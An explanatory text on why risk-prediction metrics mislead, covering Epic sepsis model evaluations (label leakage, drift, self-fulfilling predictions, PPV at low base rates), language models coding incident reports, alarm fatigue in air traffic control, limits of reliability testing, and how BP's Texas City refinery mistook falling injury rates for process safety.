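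In a second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at timing. They examined 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a chosen moment and then moved that moment earlier.

| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% |
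| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | 5.9% |
| Before any order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% |

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* gives the first three results as 87, 62 and 53 percent, the last close to chance. When the researchers counted only scores given before any sign of treatment, the model flagged one in five of the patients who developed sepsis.

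A doctor who suspects sepsis in a feverish, confused patient orders a blood culture to look for bacteria, measures lactate and starts antibiotics. Those orders enter the health record within minutes, and the model, which used antibiotics as one of its inputs, raises the patient's score. When the patient later meets the formal criteria for sepsis, the model's apparent prediction has come partly from the doctor's reaction to the illness, a problem researchers call label leakage. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. Among patients who received antibiotics, the median order came 55 minutes before they met the criteria.

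Leakage explains only part of the fall in performance, because the record also contains less information about the patient earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues counted a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, they built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction was therefore hard for both models, and reliance on doctors' orders probably explains much of the additional drop in Epic's.

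The study covered one medical centre, and an order is only a rough sign of what a doctor was thinking, since some doctors measure lactate without suspecting sepsis. Still, the choice of cut-off strongly affects how to interpret other results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first Epic model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Michigan's results alone ranged from 0.47 to 0.87, so differences between hospitals need not be the main cause of that spread.

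Developers can guard against leakage by testing a model only on information that staff had before they made the decision the model is meant to inform. The same precaution applies to written reports. The analyst who chooses the primary problem for an ASRS report also writes its short synopsis, sometimes using details absent from the public record. A program given the synopsis may therefore reproduce the analyst's choice easily but do worse on a new report that no analyst has summarised.

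### Changes between sites and over time

Epic's first model used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains. A model like this depends on the patterns in its training data holding in other hospitals and later years. Researchers call it drift when those patterns gradually stop holding.

The simplest change is in how common the event is. Suppose that developers train a well-calibrated model in a hospital where 10 percent of patients develop sepsis, and another hospital, where 5 percent do, starts using it. If sepsis looks the same in both places, the second hospital can correct each prediction by converting it to odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

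new odds = old odds × (5/95) ÷ (10/90)

A predicted risk of 30 percent then becomes about 17 percent. AUROC would not show that the original probabilities were too high, because it does not measure calibration.

A model is harder to correct when the meaning of its measurements changes. American hospitals face a quality measure that encourages them to treat sepsis early. If doctors respond by giving antibiotics to more patients who turn out not to have sepsis, an antibiotic order becomes weaker evidence of the illness. Rescaling the model's probabilities will not fix this, because the model now gives too much weight to antibiotic orders. Developers need to retrain it on recent data. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own records.

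Some models transfer well between hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 encounters in another organisation's emergency departments (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*). Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. This is good evidence against the idea that every hospital needs its own model. It is weaker evidence that the model gives early warning, because a model that relied on doctors' orders could also transfer well. Doctors in most hospitals order similar tests when they suspect sepsis.

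### Predictions that change the data

Unlike a weather forecast, a hospital's prediction about a patient is supposed to affect what happens. Researchers call this performative prediction. If a model changes how staff behave, the data collected after its introduction will differ from its training data in ways that depend on the model.

#### A successful warning that looks false

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without early treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Doctors treat all flagged patients early and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations. The positive predictive value falls from 40 to 20 percent, and the AUROC of the alarm falls from 0.81 to 0.72. The hospital's records contain 80 apparent false alarms, but 20 of these were for patients who would have deteriorated without early treatment. Nobody can identify those 20 patients because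 there is no record of what would have happened to them without it.

Retraining can then undo the benefit. A model retrained on the new data would estimate a 20 percent risk for patients like these. If the hospital treats only patients above 30 percent, it will stop treating them, and their risk will return to 40 percent. The next round of retraining will put them back above the threshold. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) discusses work by Perdomo and colleagues on when repeated retraining produces a stable model, which it never would in this example. The developer could break the cycle by recording who received treatment and estimating each patient's risk without it, although this requires assumptions or data about similar untreated patients.

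Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might withdraw a useful model because its measured performance had fallen. They suggest that this possibility could change how people interpret poor results, such as those from Michigan in 2021. Staff responses to the model's alerts are unlikely to explain the Michigan results, however. According to Kamran and colleagues, the 2021 study left out hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted staff. Their own analysis included those hospitalisations and produced a similar result.

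#### A harmful prediction that comes true

Doctors can do harm when they withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to do badly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre decides to reserve it for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. Researchers train a model on past patients, all of whom received radiotherapy, and find that those with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. The centre therefore stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would have helped.

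The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

| Tumour growth | Patients | Alive at six months when all receive treatment | Alive at six months when only slow-growing tumours receive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Slow | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The new policy leads to 20 more deaths within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model was working better.

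Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen without unusual assumptions about the treatment. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. Their analysis covers a simple setting with two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. The meaning of a change in AUROC there depends on the earlier policy and on whether the model predicts a good or a bad outcome. For example, if a hospital now treats patients at high risk of a heart attack, a fall in AUROC is a good sign if it previously treated no one, but a bad sign if it previously treated everyone.

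They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital then observes 20 percent. A calibration check would reveal that something had changed, but not whether the model was responsible, since other treatments or the mix of patients might have changed too.

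The most reliable way to test a model is an experiment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This shows whether using the model helps patients, which neither AUROC nor calibration can establish.

#### Inspectors find more where they look more

Predictions can also change what people observe without changing the hazards. Suppose two factories are equally dangerous and every inspection finds five violations. Last year inspectors visited the first factory six times and the second four times, so they recorded 30 violations at the first and 20 at the second. A model trained on these totals will rate the first factory as more dangerous.

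If the agency divides its ten visits in proportion to past violations, it will again make six and four visits, and the original imbalance will persist indefinitely. If it sends every inspector to the factory with the highest total, the second factory will have no recorded violations the next year, and the model will appear to have been right. Obermeyer and colleagues point out a similar problem in policing, where recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups.

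Dividing violations by visits corrects this example, because both factories have five violations per visit. It would not be enough if inspectors visited one factory only after complaints, when they were more likely to find something wrong. An agency also cannot calculate a rate for a factory it never visits. It can collect data that do not depend on earlier predictions by setting aside some inspections for randomly chosen sites, as OSHA did in the programme that Johnson and colleagues studied.

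### Language models as coders

Large language models can classify incident narratives by following written instructions. Krifors and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini on 200 Swedish reports that two expert pharmacists had classified. The model's answer on whether an incident involved medication differed from the pharmacists' in eight cases, or 4 percent. In one of these, the model had classified the name of a sales catalogue as a drug. Its answer on the type of medication error, such as prescribing or dispensing, differed in 23.5 percent of cases.

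The quality of the instructions made a large difference. When the researchers first gave the model examples from the staff's inconsistent classifications, it agreed with manual coding only about half the time. Results improved when they wrote explicit rules, added the pharmacists' informal rules of thumb and used a second prompt to check each answer. They also proposed running the process several times and sending a report to a person when the answers differed. Even so, if a 4 percent error rate applied equally to all 13,000 of the region's yearly reports, it would inflate the count of medication errors as badly as in the earlier example.

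Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to recode the FDA's device reports. The model's event type differed from the manufacturer's in 119 of 1,841 cases. Human reviewers examined a sample of the reports in which at least one code differed. When they had a preference, they chose the model's event type 88 percent of the time and its description of the device problem 74 percent of the time. These figures do not give an error rate for the whole collection, because the reviewers did not check reports in which all the codes matched. The reviewers agreed with one another only 81 percent of the time on event type and 76 percent on device problems.

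Checking the results with another language model is cheaper but less convincing. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, it chose its own event types in 86 percent of the cases where it made a choice. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose GPT-4.1's event types in 67 percent.

Error rates are much higher when a program has to identify several causes at once. Ahmadi (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to classify the human factors behind aviation accidents. After training, the model chose exactly the right set of categories in 18 percent of cases, up from 4 percent, and was at least partly correct in 88 percent. The models used for coding in all three studies date from spring 2025 or earlier. Current ones would probably make fewer errors, but they will still have to work from narratives about which experts disagree.

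Better coding can make categories consistent across wards. It can also remove artificial breaks in a long series if an organisation recodes its old reports with the same instructions, though switching to a new language model could introduce another break. Coding can recover some missing values from the text of reports, but not a measurement that nobody took, such as a lactate level. Rango, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Based Approach for Coding Information from Free-Text*, set out to extract the location of a fall and any injury from Italian hospital reports.

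A language model might extract signs of illness from medical notes, giving developers an alternative to cost as a proxy. People would still have to recognise that cost was the wrong label. Leakage could get worse, because a doctor's note of "possible sepsis" reveals suspicion even more clearly than an order for a blood culture. The developer would need to know when each note was written and exclude those written too late.

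Feedback is the hardest problem to solve with better coding. A language model could identify from the notes when a warning had prompted a doctor to start treatment, which would help researchers separate treated from untreated patients. But the notes cannot show what would have happened to a treated patient without the warning. Similarly, if inspectors never visited a factory, there are no inspection reports to code.

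## Rare events and false alarms

A model trained on complete and correctly coded records can still raise mostly false alarms. When the event is rare, safe cases vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small error rate among the safe cases can produce more false alarms than there are dangerous cases.

### From the base rate to the share of true alarms

Let p be the base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurs. The model flags a part of these cases equal to its sensitivity, so true alarms make up sensitivity × p of all cases. Among the remaining 1 − p, it wrongly flags a part equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

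PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Researchers at Tufts Medical Center and two Dutch universities measured all three inputs for the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Their study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, covered 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston in 2024. Sepsis developed in 3.3 percent of them. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model had a sensitivity of 62 percent and a specificity of 87.6 percent:

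PPV = (0.62 × 0.033) ÷ (0.62 × 0.033 + 0.124 × 0.967) ≈ 0.146

The model flagged 650 of the 1,049 stays with sepsis and roughly 3,800 of the 30,902 without it, so about one alarm in seven was correct.

The same calculation is simpler in odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

For this model the multiplier is 0.62 ÷ 0.124, or 5. The odds of sepsis before an alarm were about 1 to 29, so after an alarm they were about 1 to 6.

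Now suppose a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity is used to detect an event with a base rate of 1 in 100,000. An alarm still multiplies the odds by five, but this raises them to only 1 in 20,000. In ten million cases, the detector would catch 62 of the 100 events and raise about 1.24 million false alarms.

Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 events would still raise about 12,400 false alarms for each true one. For half of its alarms to be true, the original detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about six in every million safe cases, instead of 124,000.

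An alarm with a low PPV can still be useful. If a nurse can check a patient in five minutes, it may be worth making seven checks to catch one case of sepsis early. A 1-in-20,000 alarm could be worth answering if the response were another automatic test that cost almost nothing, but not if it were a plant shutdown.

A second check can also raise the odds. If a bedside examination were as informative as the model and independent of it, patients who tested positive on both would have a 46 percent chance of sepsis. But the nurse will look at some of the same signs that raised the score, such as fever and a fast pulse, so the second check will raise the odds by less.

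Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the base rate. Sepsis was ten times as common among the Tufts patients over 69 as among those under 34 (7.0 percent against 0.7 percent). The PPV was nevertheless lower in the older group (13.7 percent against 22.9 percent), because the model wrongly flagged 32 percent of the older patients who did not have sepsis but under 1 percent of the younger ones. It caught only 35 percent of sepsis cases in the younger group. A hospital that applied the overall figures to either group would misjudge how reliable its alarms were and how many cases it missed.

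### The second Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the first Epic model in outside tests. The second version uses decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own records. Epic says that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

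*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model before switching it on. The old and updated versions both scored every patient every 15 minutes, and staff saw alerts from the updated one. Because hospitals choose their own alert thresholds, the researchers compared the sites using the score that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases at each one.

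| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, next four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The new model outperformed the old one at every site and threshold and on every measure. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7 to 14 percent. No site ran the new model without local tuning, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the tuning and how much from a better design.

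The earlier model drew on doctors' own treatment orders, which undermined it. The new model also held up better against this problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The median correct alarm came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site.

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital could not safely copy another's. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan would need an alarm threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37. A high AUROC did not guarantee reliable alarms. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and the best specificity, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

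Wong and colleagues found that the model worked better at sites where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict, and it was more common at the two sites with the lowest AUROCs, both large specialist centres.

The study calculated the 60 percent sensitivity without patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model had no usable score for them before sepsis began, so at this threshold it gave warning in about 42 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

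Two features of the design may have made the model look more accurate than it was. The definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis did not count as a missed case. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which would help the alert count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates at all four sites were similar to those in earlier years, which suggests that this second effect was small. The Tufts hospitals avoided it by running the model without showing clinicians the scores. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

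### Counting patients or counting predictions

The two PPV rows in the table describe the same model on the same patients. They differ because a patient who stays several days receives hundreds of scores, and researchers can judge either the whole stay or each score.

A hypothetical patient arrives on Monday and scores above the alert threshold at ten hourly checks that day. The patient settles, then scores above the threshold again at the two hourly checks before sepsis begins on Thursday. An analyst who counts patients records one success, while an analyst who checks whether sepsis followed each hourly alert within eight hours records ten false alarms and two true alarms.

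The Tufts researchers counted both by patient and by prediction. For the count by patient, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. For the count by prediction, each hour they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| Tufts analysis | AUROC | PPV |
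|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% |
| Per prediction, with alerts muted for eight hours | 0.53 | Not given |

A PPV of 4 percent means 24 false alarms for every true one. The researchers argue that counting by patient inflates performance, because it discards the false alarms that septic patients set off earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis also had short stays (median 4.7 hours), so they had few chances to cross the threshold.

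The size of the drop at Tufts may not apply elsewhere. The study used Epic's "global" version, which nobody had tuned to the hospitals' own patients. At the four sites that had tuned theirs, the AUROC per prediction was between 0.75 and 0.86 over four hours. The Tufts study cites another test of a locally trained version, with an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours. The method also affects the result, since the Tufts researchers calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them.

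Counting by patient does not always give the higher figure. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tested a different model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.67 when they counted every hourly prediction and about the same when they used each patient's highest score. The longer a hospital monitors a patient, the higher that patient's highest score will be by chance, and the Berlin patients without sepsis were observed for longer. When the researchers evened out the observation times, the AUROC for highest scores rose by 0.08.

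The right count depends on what staff do with an alarm. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the PPV per encounter is the relevant figure. Wong and colleagues estimate that hospitals would then handle four to eight alerts for each case of sepsis at any point in the stay. If a nurse goes to the bedside after every alert to look for sepsis in the next four hours, the estimate is 24 to 69 alerts per case.

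Many hospitals limit the number of alarms by muting the model for a time after each alert. In the Berlin data, at a threshold that caught 80 percent of cases, a four-hour mute cut alarms among patients without sepsis from 0.55 to 0.14 per patient per hour. For 20 such patients, alarms would fall from 11 an hour to about three. Muting cannot make the remaining alarms more accurate, and it can hide important ones. The Tufts researchers think this is why their AUROC fell almost to the level of guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the mute then covered the hours just before the illness began.

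That result is less worrying if the first alert leads staff to watch the patient more closely, because they then need the later alerts less. It is reasonably accurate for a ward where a nurse checks the patient once, finds nothing and moves on.

### Alarm fatigue

After many useless alarms, people may respond to the next one slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. Some of the most detailed evidence on it comes from air traffic control, where radar systems raise a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close together.

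Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 American facilities and recordings of what controllers said. Controllers made no response to 62 percent of alerts at en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, or to 44 percent at terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. None of those cases led to an operational error. In 67 percent of the cases where controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were nuisances.

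The range matches the combined share of alerts that got no response and alerts that came after the controller had acted. At terminal facilities, 44 percent got no response and 67 percent of the other 56 percent came after the controller had acted, for a total of about 81 percent. The same sum for en route centres is about 87 percent. A year later, the same team published a lower estimate in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), calling 62 percent of en route and 44 percent of terminal alerts unnecessary, which are the shares that got no response.

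A nuisance alert in this sense is not necessarily a false alarm. The aircraft may have been converging, and the system may have followed its rules correctly, but the controller already knew. A PPV calculation would count such an alert as a success. The lack of a recorded response is imperfect evidence that an alert was a nuisance, because the alert may prompt a controller to check the screen, judge that the aircraft will pass safely and say nothing. The recordings would not show that check.

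#### Whether nuisance alerts slow people down

Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that so many nuisance alerts could make controllers less responsive to real ones, but they did not measure this. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) measured it in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, using radar tracks around 497 alerts, of which 47 percent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often. Many controllers had dealt with the conflict before the alert came.

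In the laboratory study *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a task resembling flight control while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with them less often and did better on the flying task. Ignoring an unreliable alert may have been a sensible use of their attention.

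The two findings are compatible. En route controllers can follow a conflict on their own screens, so they depend less on the alert, and distrusting it does less harm. Alarm fatigue should do more damage where the alarm is the only sign of danger, or where people are too busy to look for others. The controller study also compared facilities with one another, so it cannot rule out an effect that was equally strong at all of them.

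Organisations sometimes disable or silence alarms too. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a paper from the international federation of controllers' associations, describes an approach control unit that turned off its conflict alerts because technicians could not adjust them to the separation distances the unit used. A South American provider silenced an audible alarm because it went off all day. Very high false alarm rates can also result from a technical fault rather than the rarity of conflicts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports that experts judged 313 of 315 alerts in West African upper airspace to be false. These false alerts occurred partly because the system had incorrectly combined aircraft positions from different sensors.

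#### Making alerts more informative

Conflict alerts were common in the airport's control tower before the midair collision near Washington in January 2025. According to testimony by Homendy, the head of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, alerts were audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the preceding half-hour. Three different algorithms can trigger an alert, but all three produce the same sound and flashing letters, so the controller had to work out from other information how serious each conflict was.

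It is unclear whether alarm fatigue affected the controller's response. The controller finished an exchange with another aircraft and then spoke to the helicopter, about six seconds after the final alert began. The NTSB has nevertheless asked the FAA to make conflict alerts vary with the severity of the conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended graded alerts in 2007.

They also proposed a kind of snooze button that would let a controller silence an alert, which would return if the situation met further criteria. With a sepsis model, the hospital could similarly let a new alert through if the patient's score rose well above the level that set off the first, instead of muting every alert for eight hours. This would add some false alarms, and the hospital would have to test how many.

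### What a clean record proves

Rare events also make it hard to show that a system is safe. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time it operates, independently of the other times. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

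The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If an automatic valve has closed correctly in all 300 attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 successes cannot establish that. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound only to about 1 in 63.

The same limit applies to testing a prediction model. For an event with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a test as large as the one at Tufts would have a 73 percent chance of containing no events at all. In that case, developers could not measure the model's sensitivity. Users could also learn almost nothing from a year without a missed event.

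For a system that runs continuously, n is the number of hours. Aircraft designers may want the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per hour. Demonstrating that would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years, and any software update during that time would change the system being tested.

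Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, analyzed this problem at NASA with an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would fail once in ten billion hours on average. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies around the clock would wait an average of about 114 years for one failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. In one, developers fix each fault as they find it, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line. They did this for six experimental programs. Even if the failure rate followed the line exactly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

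The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can cover for another. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because programmers may make similar mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. If just 1 percent of one version's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both will fail together once in ten million hours. To rule out such a small overlap, engineers would again need an impractical amount of testing.

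Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had earlier made a similar case about very high reliability. A clean record is weak evidence that a system will keep working. Someone who starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run another 1,000 without failing.

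### Adding other evidence

These results limit what engineers can learn from failure-free operation alone. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore argues that the effort is worthwhile where possible, because people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

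Modest reliability targets require a manageable number of tests. To support a claim that an emergency shutdown fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 3,000 successful tests, and simulation can supply many more. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system to their one-in-a-billion standard if each test took a tenth of a second. It would take over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, and 1.3 years for one that receives a single input a day.

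Slower systems usually take longer to test, and somebody also has to determine whether each answer was correct. Simulations test only the situations their designers thought to include, in the proportions they chose. A million simulated landings without a crash put an upper bound of three in a million on the crash rate in simulation, but a real runway may present a combination of ice, crosswind and sensor failure that none of the simulations contained.

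Engineers can also combine evidence about components. Suppose a tank has two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. Testing each valve 3,000 times without a failure supports a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each, and so about 1 in a million for both if they fail independently. Testing the pair directly would take three million trials. As with the two programs, this reduction in testing depends on independence, and the failure of a shared air supply could disable both valves at once.

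Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend choosing designs with reliability analysis in mind. Engineers can model reliability accurately only if the system has few interacting components and those components affect one another in simple ways. This simplicity also makes it easier to prove mathematically that a design meets its specification, which engineers can do without waiting for failures. The proof does not rule out mistakes in the specification itself.

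Precursors, the less serious events that can lead to an accident, offer a third source of support because they happen often enough to count:

P(accident) = P(precursor) × P(accident | precursor)

If a precursor occurs once in 10,000 hours and leads to an accident once in 1,000 times, it should cause about one accident every ten million hours. A large operator could estimate how often the precursor occurs from a few months of records. Estimating how often it leads to an accident is much harder, because most precursors end harmlessly and there may not have been any accidents yet.

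## Whether minor incidents predict major accidents

Counting minor incidents helps to estimate the risk of a major accident only if those incidents are precursors of that accident. A company that counts cut fingers and twisted ankles will have plenty of data, but it needs a reason to think that these injuries are related to explosions. Many companies have used a ratio from the early days of industrial safety as that reason.

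### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. He based the estimate on insurance claims and employers' records. Employers seldom recorded accidents that hurt nobody, so the figure of 300 was the least certain of the three.

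Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a pyramid with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing minor incidents would reduce major injuries. This is true only if the proportions stay fixed and accidents of every severity have the same causes. That is plausible for a single hazard. If workers keep tripping over the same loose cable, whether someone gets a bruise or a broken hip is largely a matter of luck, and removing the cable prevents both.

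A link between minor incidents and major accidents is much less plausible for a plant's total incident count, which mixes different hazards. Engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers slips, falls and dropped objects, from process safety, which covers keeping dangerous materials and energy contained. A slip often hurts one person slightly, while a leak of flammable vapour usually hurts nobody but very occasionally kills many people. The yearly figures below are invented.

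| Hazard | Minor injuries before | Minor injuries after | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and falls | 96 | 48 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Leaks | 4 | 8 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 0.124 | 0.212 |

This plant has halved its slips and let its leaks double. Injuries have fallen by 44 percent, but expected deaths have risen by 71 percent. The original 0.1 deaths a year from leaks could represent one explosion a century that kills ten people, so managers might watch the injury rate improve for decades before an explosion gave them reason to doubt that the plant had become safer.

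### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the instruments showed the level falling as the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, and the pressure opened relief valves to a drum that vented straight into the air. The liquid shot out of the vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 others.

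Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told BP's chief executive for refining and marketing that their injury rate was the "best ever". Other records were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, losses of containment, in which a hazardous material escapes from its pipes or vessels, rose from 399 to 607 a year. The completion rate for process safety actions fell from 95 to 79 percent, against a target of 90 percent. By the end of 2004, staff had completed only a third of the actions from process safety incident investigations.

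The equipment was in poor condition too. In a 2003 maintenance review, the part of the refinery that contained the tower fell below the minimum standard on 22 of 24 counts. In 2004 the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country for mechanical availability, or how much time equipment is available to run. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level transmitter, sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but nobody repaired them. Total maintenance spending would have been a misleading indicator, because it rose by 33 percent in 2003–2004 and much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.

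The most relevant warnings came from the tower's own earlier startups. In more than three-quarters of its startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range the transmitter could measure, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report these events, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

Executives paid most attention to the injury rate. BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not because injury rates had improved. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion found that managers were judged on injuries during their own tenure, but the consequences of putting off repairs might fall on their successors. The refinery's process safety manager said that completion of safety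 actions had declined since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's business plan warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

BP also set up an outside panel under former US secretary of state James Baker to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable. The company collected some process safety data but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. It also combined figures as they moved up the hierarchy, so formal reports to the head of refining and marketing no longer showed each refinery separately.

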